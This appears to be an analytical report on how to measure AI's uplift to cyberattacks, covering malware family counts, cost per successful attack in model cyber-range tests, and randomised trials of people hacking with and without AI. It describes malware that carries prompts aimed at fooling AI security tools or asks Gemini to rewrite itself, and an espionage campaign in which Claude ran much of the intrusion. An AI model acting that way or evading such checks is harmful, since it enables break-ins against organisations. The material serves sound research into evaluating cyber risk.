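Analysts can group samples by shared code. Software unpacks each program, splits it into functions (blocks of instructions that each do one job) and measures how many functions two programs have in common. If one program has 200 functions, another has 220 and 180 appear in both, the pair has 240 distinct functions and an overlap of 75%. An analyst who requires 70% overlap for a family would count one family, while an analyst who requires 80% would count two. Unrelated gangs can also look related if they copy the same leaked source code.

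Analysts can instead run the programs in a sandbox and compare their behavior, such as which files they change and which servers they contact. A packed copy behaves like the original, so packing affects this comparison less. However, all ransomware encrypts files, so a loose comparison groups rival products together. Some samples also do nothing in a sandbox.

The easiest method uses the labels that antivirus products have already given each file. AVClass, for example, strips out generic words such as "Trojan", merges known aliases and keeps the family name that the most products use. Aliases it fails to merge create extra families. The malware that Ukraine's computer emergency team calls LAMEHUG appears as PROMPTSTEAL in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), so anyone who combined the two sources by name would count it twice.

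### The same years in different units

Changing the unit can reverse a trend. Symantec's *Internet Security Threat Report Volume 23* (2018) gives these figures for ransomware:

| | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New variants | 342,000 | 241,000 | 350,000 |
| New families | 30 | 98 | 28 |
| Detections per day | 933 | 1,271 | 1,242 |
| Average ransom demand | | $1,070 | $522 |

In 2017, new variants rose by 46% while new families fell by 71%. The year before, new variants had fallen by about 30% and new families had more than tripled. Symantec concluded that established gangs were still productive in 2017, but that they were innovating less or fewer new gangs were appearing.

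Detections on customers' machines barely changed in 2017, so neither count of new threats tracked them. Symantec excluded WannaCry and NotPetya, the year's two most prominent outbreaks, from the detection figures because it considered them atypical. It blocked 5.4 billion WannaCry attacks that year, but WannaCry adds only one to a count of malware families.

A count of new families also misses old families that grow or improve. Detections of Emotet, a banking Trojan that dates from 2014, rose by 2,000% in the last quarter of 2017. Another banking Trojan, Trickybot, began using EternalBlue, the attack code that WannaCry had used to spread across networks.

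The Chinese antivirus company Antiy publishes a running total of the threats its engine can detect. On 15 May 2026 the total was 18,572,672 variants in 57,857 families, or about 321 variants per family (Antiy, 2026). The engine has been in development since 2001, so most of these threats may not have been active that month.

A variant in Antiy's statistics evidently covers many files. Kaspersky's systems find 500,000 malicious files a day, enough to exceed Antiy's total variant count in just over five weeks. In the week to 15 May, Antiy added 6,140 variants and 33 families, while its systems analysed more than 2 million new files a day, many of them presumably harmless. The number of new threats that week could therefore be in the thousands or the dozens, depending on whether one counts variants or families.

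### An effective number of families

A plain count of families treats one with a single sample the same as one with a million. Ecologists have a similar problem with species, and one of their solutions is to calculate an effective number. Applied to malware, it would be:

**Effective number of families = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)**

Here pᵢ is the share of samples that belong to family i. The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when the family of a randomly chosen sample is harder to guess. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally large families that would make guessing just as hard.

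In an invented example, ten families have 100 samples each. Every share is 0.1, the entropy is 2.303 and the effective number is 10. Then one family grows to 9,100 samples. Its share becomes 0.91 and each of the others has 0.01, so the entropy is 0.086 + 0.414 = 0.500 and the effective number is about 1.65. The total number of samples has grown tenfold, but the collection has become much less varied. The table adds some other changes to the same starting point:

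| Change from the starting case | Samples | Families | Effective number |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| One family grows to 9,100 samples | 10,000 | 10 | 1.65 |
| Every family grows to 1,000 samples | 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| A new family appears with one sample | 1,001 | 11 | 10.06 |
| A tool mistakes one family for ten new ones | 1,000 | 19 | 12.6 |

This is an illustration, not an industry standard, but real collections can be very uneven. Judging by the family sizes that Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues reported, their one-day intake contained 1,057 families, but the effective number of families was at most about 29.

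The effective number has serious weaknesses as a measure of threat. If every family grows tenfold because gangs are attacking ten times as many people, the effective number doesn't change. A new family with one sample barely changes it, even if that sample is a spy agency's best tool. When one family grows to make up most of the collection, the effective number falls, although the cause may be a real epidemic.

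### Google's families that use AI

Families are also the unit in one of the best-known claims about AI malware. Geller described the families that Google had found by November 2025 as ones that "use AI to reinvent themselves and hide from defenders". Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five, with the state of each:

| Family | How it uses AI | State in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL, gives an attacker remote control | Carries prompts meant to get past AI-based security tools | Observed in operations |
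| PROMPTFLUX, installs itself behind a decoy program | Asks Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK, ransomware | Has a model write scripts that search for, steal and encrypt files | Experimental |
| PROMPTSTEAL, steals documents | Has a model write the commands it runs | Observed in operations |
| QUIETVAULT, steals developers' login tokens | Uses AI tools on the victim's computer to look for more secrets | Observed in operations |

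Only PROMPTFLUX was designed to rewrite its own code, but its developer had disabled that function in the samples Google examined, and Google judged that the malware couldn't yet compromise a victim's device or network. FRUITSHELL is on the list because of the prompts it contains, and Google doesn't describe it as calling a model. PROMPTSTEAL was the most clearly new of the three families in use, as the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a live operation. But CrowdStrike judged that this novelty didn't bring much efficacy uplift.

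The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described HONESTCUE, malware that uses Gemini to write the code for its second stage and runs that code in memory. The second stage therefore leaves no file on disk to count. The first stage appeared in many slightly different samples, all submitted to VirusTotal by a single submitter. Google thinks one person or a small group was probably still testing the idea, in which case counting samples would mean counting each test as another threat.

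Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described three more families. Attackers linked to Russia used two of them, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain harmless model-written filler code to disguise their purpose. LONGSTREAM's filler checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times. The third, PROMPTSPY, attacks Android phones. It sends Gemini a description of the screen and carries out the taps and swipes that Gemini returns.

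The number of malware families Google had named in these reports rose from five to nine in the six months to May. This 80% increase is a poor measure of growth in AI malware, because the nine include test projects as well as tools in real use, and the total depends on which malware Google's researchers find and decide to name. Unit 42's much larger collection also included both demonstrations and real attacks.

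### Counting techniques

Techniques offer another way to measure novelty. MITRE's ATT&CK is a catalogue of attackers' methods "grounded in real-world observations" (MITRE, 2026). It divides attacks into tactics, which are the attacker's goals, and techniques, which are ways to reach them. Stealing login details is a tactic, and copying passwords from a computer's operating system is one technique for it. Many techniques have more specific sub-techniques.

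The release notes in MITRE's *Updates* (2025) and in the April and October 2026 editions give these totals for attacks on organisations' ordinary computer systems:

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 475 |
| April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |

The number of techniques grew by 5% in a year, while the annual number of new CVEs doubled. Even this growth partly depends on how MITRE organises the catalogue. MITRE created the fifteenth tactic by splitting "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". It also turned nine techniques in its separate catalogue for industrial systems into sub-techniques of broader ones, which lowered the number of techniques without removing any attacker behaviour from the catalogue.

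In the Anthropic study *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) test whether the number of techniques is a useful indicator of danger. They examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched what each account had done with Claude to ATT&CK techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker, the help Claude could give and the actual or possible impact.

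The correlation between an account's number of techniques and its risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains about 7% (0.27 squared) of the variation in the scores. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, yet the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

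The highest-scoring attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, ran an espionage campaign that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It stood out because Claude ran much of the operation itself, using open-source hacking tools to find systems, break into them and move through the network. A person set the strategy and directed the final theft of data.

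Anthropic's score isn't an independent measure of harm, because the company designed it, Claude graded part of it, and it gives extra points for access through tools that allow automation. The sample also includes only people who used Claude, got caught and left enough evidence to analyse. But the GTG-1002 case doesn't depend on the score, because the break-ins were real and the number of techniques was ordinary.

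All 13,873 actions in the study fitted existing ATT&CK categories, so a measure that counted only techniques missing from the catalogue would have scored the whole year as zero. The catalogue had no category for an AI agent choosing its own next step, so the new part of the GTG-1002 attack didn't appear in the data. MITRE added several AI-related techniques in October 2026, so an analyst who dated new methods by when they entered the catalogue would date them well after attackers had begun using AI in this way.

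### The case against requiring novelty

The equation for expected harm has no term for novelty, and AI can raise all four of its factors while attackers keep using familiar methods. Attackers can make more attempts if each one is cheaper, and faster attacks can succeed before defenders react. A novelty score gives these changes little or no weight.

Suppose 1,000 companies run a program with a newly published flaw, and 50 of them install the fix each day. A gang that needs ten days to write working attack code finds 500 companies still exposed. If AI cuts the work to one day, the gang finds 950. It can break into 90% more companies using the same technique and malware family.

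Google has since found attackers using a system built for this kind of race. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes exploit_agent, which compares widely used software before and after each update, works out what the developers fixed, writes attack code and runs it without human help. Its automation is new, but exploiting a published flaw before people install the fix is an old method. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, as saying that attackers were mostly still going after known, unfixed problems, "just with much greater speed and scale". Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had breached.

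THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) gives a similar picture. It summarises reports released around the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, which found that phishing, stolen passwords, exposed services and badly configured systems remained central risks. In one set of findings, identity or access privileges played a part in 75% of completed investigations. Another finding put breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to others, at under 30 minutes. A novelty score would miss this kind of change. But familiar methods would also dominate if AI had made no difference, so their persistence alone isn't evidence of uplift.

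There are also signs of more novelty. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about when attackers start using it. Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025, according to Otto. AI helping attackers find flaws could explain the rise, but one month is weak evidence and the count doesn't show how attackers found the flaws. Other novelty counts are easier to inflate. After developers fixed two flaws in the programming language PHP on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written many of them.

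Defenders have good reason to care about novelty. They often need only apply an existing fix or defence against a known method, but they may have to invent one against a new method. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed groups gain "breakthrough capabilities" from AI. That finding is relevant to whether defenders needed new kinds of protection, but it doesn't rule out substantial uplift, because helping attackers break into more companies by an old method is also uplift.

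A technique that is already catalogued can also be new to the person using it. If AI lets a novice move through a company's network as a professional would, the novice has gained a great deal, but the list of known techniques stays the same. Guru and colleagues saw more low- and mid-skilled attackers using Claude in live operations during the second half of their study. Account records aren't enough to establish that this was uplift, because they don't show what those attackers could have done without a model.

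### When AI disguises old malware as new

AI can also cause software that sorts malware into families to classify it incorrectly. A criminal could ask a model to translate an old password stealer into another programming language and reorganise its code. A tool that compares functions might then find almost no overlap with the original, and antivirus products might give the new version a different name. Comparing how the two versions behave in a sandbox should work better, because the new one still steals passwords, but a model can add pointless actions that make this comparison less reliable too.

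In the last row of the effective-number table, a model has rewritten one family's 100 samples in ten different ways, ten samples each way, and the tool classifies each group of ten as a new family. The count of families rises from 10 to 19, and the effective number from 10 to 12.6. An analyst would report rapid innovation, even though the criminals still have the same ten programs.

PROMPTFLUX shows that someone has at least tried to automate such rewriting. One version prompts Gemini every hour to rewrite the program's entire source code. Google's analysts still recognised the versions they found as one family, but they had only a few to study. A company that receives hundreds of thousands of files a day has to leave most of the sorting to software.

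AI can also make the count of families too low. The ransomware programs FunkLocker and RALord already share flaws that came from WormGPT. If unrelated criminals get their code from the same model, a tool that groups programs by shared code may merge their work into one family. The count could then fall while AI brought more people into crime.

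## The cost of a successful attack in model tests

AI can make a familiar attack much cheaper without adding a file, family or technique to any count. Evaluators can look for this directly by having a model attack a test system many times and dividing the total cost by the number of successes. The resulting cost per success helps to show who could afford such an attack, though it covers only the part of the attack that the test includes.

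### Expected cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes this measure as a companion to the success rate, which is what most evaluations report. Irregular is a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities. It argues that a success rate of 1% sounds harmless, but an attacker often needs only one success and can afford several hundred attempts. Its measure is:

**Expected cost per success = total cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes**

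The expected cost of a successful attack is the average cost per attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $3 and 1% of attempts succeed, the expected cost is $300, though an unlucky attacker will pay more. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% after 100 attempts ($300) and about 95% after 300 attempts ($900).

A second model might succeed half the time at $200 an attempt, for an expected cost of $400 per success. Its success rate is 50 times the first model's, but each success costs a third more. The cost difference nearly disappears for an attacker who wants to be almost certain of success, since five attempts with the second model cost $1,000 and give a 97% chance of at least one success.

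Irregular gives two real results from an unnamed leading model:

| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Average cost of a successful attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move between computers and exploit a published flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

Irregular thinks evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved. That seems right for the order of magnitude, but the exact prices may be very uncertain. One success in 24 attempts would give a rate of 4.16%. If the figure rests on a single success, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost from about $190 to $38,000.

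The cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops an attempt. A successful attempt ends when the model reaches the goal, but a failed one can continue to the limit, which was 1,000 steps in the second challenge. An attacker who stopped each attempt once it had cost $10 would pay at most about $240 per success, if all the successful attempts finished within that budget.

When a model never succeeds, the cost per success can't be calculated, because that would mean dividing by zero. Irregular treats zero successes as a likely limit of the model's ability and asks evaluators to state how much they spent, since giving up after $10,000 is much stronger evidence of a limit than giving up after $2. Even after many failures, the expected cost of a success can still be low. If 100 attempts at $3 each all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, which would put the expected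 cost at $100 per success.

The price of an attempted attack varies widely between models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports on tests in which an attempt used 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that developers bill for. Each attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A model that costs one-seventieth as much per attempt still costs less per success if it succeeds a twentieth as often. Prices also fall over time, so Irregular suggests publishing token counts beside the dollar figures.

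### When a failure affects the next attempt

The 95% figure assumes that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. That may be true in a test, where the evaluator resets the system each time, but it may not be true of real attacks. Suppose one company in a hundred has a weakness that the model always finds, and the other 99 have none. An attacker who tries 300 companies once each still has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one. If the attacker instead makes all 300 attempts against one company, the chance is 1%, because a company that withstands the first attempt will withstand the rest.

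Failures can also alert the defender. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure has a probability a of making the defender shut the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens gets in with this probability:

**Chance of getting in = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × a)**

The table applies this to the two invented models, with a tenth of failures shutting the attacker out in the last two rows.

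| | 1% success at $3 an attempt | 50% success at $200 an attempt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected cost per success, no alerts | $300 | $400 |
| Chance of getting into one chosen target | 9% | 91% |
| Expected cost per success if each new target takes $50 to find | $845 | $455 |

If new targets cost nothing to find, alerts don't change the expected cost of a successful attack, which stays at $300 for one model and $400 for the other, because an attacker who loses one target can move on to the next. But the $300 model uses up about eleven targets per success, compared with only 1.1 for the $400 model, so even a small cost for finding each target makes the $300 model more expensive overall.

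Irregular accepts this limit and recommends the measure for criminals who attack many systems and don't mind which ones they get into. For a state-backed group targeting one system, the probability of success in the first few attempts matters more than the price, because a single failure can warn the defenders or cause political trouble.

### The Zero Energy range

The most striking cost figures so far come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for testing attacks). The range represents the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted weak route for models to find, and its security controls are stronger.

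Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models attempted it without human help:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
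| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

An unrelated technical fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline is the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost an estimated $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that comparing the model's five hours with the five months people needed is also misleading, because those people were building the network rather than breaking into it.

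The $168 is a median, so it may differ from the expected cost per success, which is the mean cost of a run when every run succeeds. A few very long runs could push that mean well above the median. The success rate adds less uncertainty here than in Irregular's examples. Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true rate below about 78% unlikely, and at 78%, $168 per attempt would mean about $215 per success.

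GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. Both models cost about $10 or $11 per hour, so the newer one was cheaper almost entirely because it finished sooner. A success rate would not have shown this improvement, because both models succeeded in every completed run.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were much closer in a different test, so the jump from Sol's complete failure to Astra's complete success may not mean that a new ability suddenly arrived. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware, of which GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 and GPT-6 Astra 86. In a set of simulated attacks with many stages, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

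This may be partly because a long attack magnifies small differences in reliability. If an attack has ten steps and a model has an 80% chance of completing each, it completes all ten only 11% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to complete the range, but according to Thesis9, AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

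### What the test conditions do to the price

Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe the versions the public can use. A criminal would have to get around refusals and monitoring, obtain approved access under false pretences or use a model whose weights anyone can download. The Decoder reports AISI's estimate that these open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability. On that estimate, the safeguards mostly delay attackers, and by less than before, since the gap had been six to ten months.

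A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers them to have effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The $168 therefore covers getting from a foothold to the goal and excludes the cost of gaining the foothold. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

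Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff to investigate alerts and remove the intruder. A run of 42.6 hours would give a security team nearly three times as long to react as one of 15.4 hours, but with no team in this test, neither duration could make the attack fail. The earlier ranges were easier still, because they had no defensive tools and AISI didn't penalise a model for setting off alerts.

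The lack of defenders matters more in light of Irregular's results. On Irregular's shorter challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, but it avoided detection only 52% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nearly all the measured progress between the two models was therefore in skills that can be tested on a range without defenders. GPT-6 Astra also had no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests.

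Other conditions could raise or lower the price. The simulated network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so a model had less to search but also fewer ways in. The models had no internet access. Thesis9 quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test doesn't show how much harder a test the model could have passed. That is fair for the models' abilities but not for the price, since an attack on a defended company could cost far more than $168, or fail however much the attacker spent.

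The evaluators have interests too. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation and thanks the company for its "commitment to testing and security". Irregular benefits when developers want more testing, so it has reason to stress the danger, but it also depends on their cooperation, so it has reason to be polite. AISI sells nothing, and its finding that the models are dangerous supports OpenAI's decision to rate them "Critical" for cyber risk. SpecterOps, which helped build the range, is a commercial security firm.

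### Looking for the expensive steps

A full attack on a range produces a single price, which doesn't show which part of the work became cheaper. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a way to identify that part. It starts with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, collected by Google's threat researchers. From these and other incident records, it selects seven typical attack chains but names only six: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks on databases through websites, and zero-day attacks.

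The researchers divide each attack chain into seven stages, from studying the target to achieving the attacker's aim. They consider how much time, labour and specialist knowledge a human attacker needs for each stage, and how hard the stage is to repeat against many targets. A stage that holds up most attackers is a bottleneck. The researchers look for bottlenecks where AI could greatly reduce the time, labour or knowledge needed, and design tests for them.

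Suppose an attack costs $10,000, of which $8,000 goes on finding a way in, $1,000 on writing convincing emails and $1,000 on everything else. An AI tool that cuts the cost of the emails by 90% saves $900, or 9% of the total. The same percentage cut in the cost of finding a way in saves $7,200, or 72%. A test of email writing could therefore show a large improvement even though the attack would cost almost as much as before.

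Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that AI could also change who becomes a target. A software company with 50 employees faces little risk from expert intruders, mainly because they are few and have more valuable targets. If AI makes the expert steps cheap, such companies become worth attacking, even if a person still directs the attack. Tests that require a model to do everything alone would miss this. The argument is plausible, but the article supports it with models' test results, not with attacks on small companies, and Irregular gains business if people believe it.

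Rodriguez and colleagues built 50 challenges to cover the bottlenecks and tried them on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model now long outdated. It solved 12 of the 50 at least once and succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, or 16%. It did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, solving 40% of those challenges. It solved only 6.25% of the challenges that required exploiting a flaw. In Irregular's later tests, GPT-6 Astra did better at exploitation (100%) than at evasion (52%). The two sets of challenges differ in difficulty, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the reversal suggests that the bottleneck can move within two years.

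The framework is better at choosing what to test than at estimating costs. Rodriguez and colleagues propose combining their measurements into a "cost differential score", but they report success rates and a chart of where costs might fall, and give no cost figure for any stage. A model's success rate on a challenge can't be converted into a saving unless someone also knows what the stage costs a human attacker. Google was also testing its own model. It concluded that Gemini could neither carry out a complete attack nor help much with a serious one. That conclusion favored Google, but it is consistent with the model's failure on all the challenges rated hard.

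The researchers compare their set of attack chains to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation. A fixed basket doesn't account for shoppers buying more of whatever becomes cheap, and the set of attack chains has the same weakness. Suppose two kinds of attack bring in the same money and cost $1,000 each, and AI cuts the cost of one to $100. In a fixed basket with one of each, the average cost per attack falls by 45%, to $550, but an attacker who switches entirely to the cheaper kind pays 90% less. They plan to keep updating their basket, which would help, but only after attackers had switched.

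### Costs that no test includes

The price of an attack in a model test covers little more than the model's computing. A criminal also has to choose a victim, set up the software that lets the model act, and pay for servers that are hard to trace. After the break-in, the criminal has to turn access into money, such as by negotiating a ransom and laundering it. AI may reduce some of these costs too, but a cyber range doesn't measure them.

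Suppose these other costs come to $5,000 per successful attack, and a skilled human would charge $10,000 for the part that the model now does for $168. The model makes that part about 60 times cheaper, but it makes the whole attack only about 2.9 times cheaper, from $15,000 to $5,168. The drop from $429 to $168 would have cut the total by only about 5%, because computing was already a small part of it.

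Including the risk of arrest can change how models rank on cost per success, as well as the costs themselves. Suppose each attempt carries a one in 10,000 chance of arrest, and the attacker would pay $200,000 to avoid it. This adds an expected $20 to the cost of each attempt. The model that succeeds 1% of the time now costs $2,300 per success, and the one that succeeds half the time costs $440. The first model's cost rises more because it needs about a hundred $3 attempts per success, and each one risks arrest. Attackers who live where the police leave them alone may ignore this risk, so the original costs are more accurate for them.

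The price of an attack measures uplift only when compared with what the attacker would have paid without AI. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, a personal blog post by Bowley, makes this comparison for The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the range in three of ten attempts, and Bowley estimated the cost at $2,900 to $3,500 per success. A human expert charging $125 to $190 an hour would cost $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours' work, so the human looked cheaper.

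The result is sensitive to its assumptions. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours, which raises the human cost to between $2,500 and $3,800 and erases the human's advantage. AISI also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in six of ten attempts. If each attempt cost the same as before, the model's cost per successful attack would halve to between $1,450 and $1,750, below both estimates of the human cost.

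The gap between the model's cost and an expert's is much wider on Zero Energy. At Bowley's hourly rates, $168 buys between 53 and 81 minutes of an expert's time. AISI describes the range as significantly harder than The Last Ones, so an expert would almost certainly need far longer than that. But those rates are for professionals whom a company can hire legally. A criminal gang may pay its experts less, or may be unable to find one at any price. The $168 figure doesn't distinguish between saving money for a gang that has experts and letting a gang without them attempt an attack that it previously could not.

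## Trials of people attacking with and without AI

A controlled trial can show whether AI lets people carry out attacks that they couldn't manage before. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and give everyone the same tasks. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, patience and everything else, so the group without AI provides the baseline. Researchers have to guess that baseline when they rely on a malware count or the price of a model's attack. The phishing trials described earlier used the same logic but measured only how victims reacted to an email.

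Without random assignment, the effect of AI gets mixed up with the skill of the people who choose to use it. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge in a contest, compared with 46% of 958 teams without them. But in another contest, held in 2026 and described in Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, 17 of the top 25 finishers used agents, and agents were mostly brought by the people who least needed help. If strong teams are more likely to bring agents, they would beat the average even without the agents.

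A trial can also find that AI makes people worse at a task. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement.

An early cyber study by Meta used a weaker design. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that 62 employees attempted one hacking challenge using only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty also using Llama 3 405B. Neither novices nor experts did significantly better with the model. But everyone used the model second, so practice could have exaggerated its benefit, and tiredness or a slightly harder second challenge could have hidden it. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) adds that 85 people were scheduled to take part, so more than a quarter did not complete both stages.

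### RAND's trial of 157 people

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger, randomised trial that AISI commissioned RAND to run. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted a set of hacking challenges. The participants ranged from novices to technical people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. RAND gave half of the participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used as chatbots. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges.

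The challenges formed three attack chains, each a complete operation of linked steps. They covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws in software. Each chain was divided into questions, so RAND could also see how far people got before they gave up.

| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gain in completion of the easiest chain with AI | 18 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
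| Speed with AI, among those who completed a challenge | 2.2 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |
| Completion of the harder chains | almost nobody | almost nobody |

The differences in completion and speed were generally not statistically significant, so they could plausibly have arisen by chance if a few more capable people happened to land in one group. The speed figures also cover only people who finished, so the groups they compare are no longer random. If AI helped some slow novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their long times would make AI look less useful than it was.

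Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. If the same happens among criminals, AI would raise the number of people who attempt attacks more than the chance that a given attack succeeds.

The chatbots' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half, about 16 people, needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models with safeguards, and someone using an equally capable model without them might have gained more.

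### What the null result can exclude

A trial of this size can easily miss a real effect, yet results that aren't statistically significant are often reported as "no uplift". A rough calculation for the easiest chain assumes 39 novices in each group, with success rates of 30% without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points, which is consistent with AI having no effect or more than doubling the novices' chance of success.

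Novices appeared to gain 13 points more than technical participants, but this difference is also uncertain because it combines the errors of two estimates. If both groups were as small as in this calculation, the difference would have a margin of error of around 30 points. Aguirre and colleagues therefore describe the evidence for larger uplift among novices as limited.

The table shows how often a trial with 78 people in each group would find a significant difference, for several possible effects of AI. The rates are invented.

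| Success without AI | Success with AI | Efficacy uplift | Chance of a significant result |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 60% | 1.2 | about 1 in 4 |
| 50% | 72% | 1.4 | about 4 in 5 |
| 5% | 15% | 3 | about 1 in 2 |
| 5% | 20% | 4 | about 4 in 5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 | less than 1 in 10 |

The last row matters most for RAND's harder chains. If 10,000 people attempted such an attack, an increase in the success rate from 0.1% to 2% would raise the number of successes from 10 to 200. A trial of RAND's size would nearly always fail to detect this increase, because the most likely outcome is one or two successes with AI and none without.

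In the trial, novices given a leading chatbot and a working day in late 2025 did not become competent intruders. The result rules out a large effect on the harder chains, at least for these people and models. If AI had let one person in five complete a hard chain, about 16 of the 78 would have done so.

A trial in biology ran into the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* tested 153 novices on laboratory work in the summer of 2025. Of those with a language model, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, or about four people against five. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. At least part of the null result therefore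 came from faults in particular models, rather than from the inability of written advice to replace hands-on experience, so there was no good reason to expect it to hold for later models.

### The retest with AI agents

RAND's follow-up shows how quickly a null result can go out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in only when a process hung.

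They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out operations that non-experts could not in 2025. The public could use these models, unlike Mythos Preview, which was getting most of the attention at the time.

Both the models and the way of using them had changed. A participant with a chatbot had to describe the problem, copy the suggested command, run it, and work out which part of the output to paste back. Someone who doesn't recognise an important error message can get stuck at any of these steps. An agent runs the command itself, reads the whole output and tries something else. The two RAND studies cover only two of the four combinations needed to separate the effects:

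| | Person using a chatbot | Agent running the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 models | Almost nobody completed the harder chains | Not tested |
| 2026 models | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

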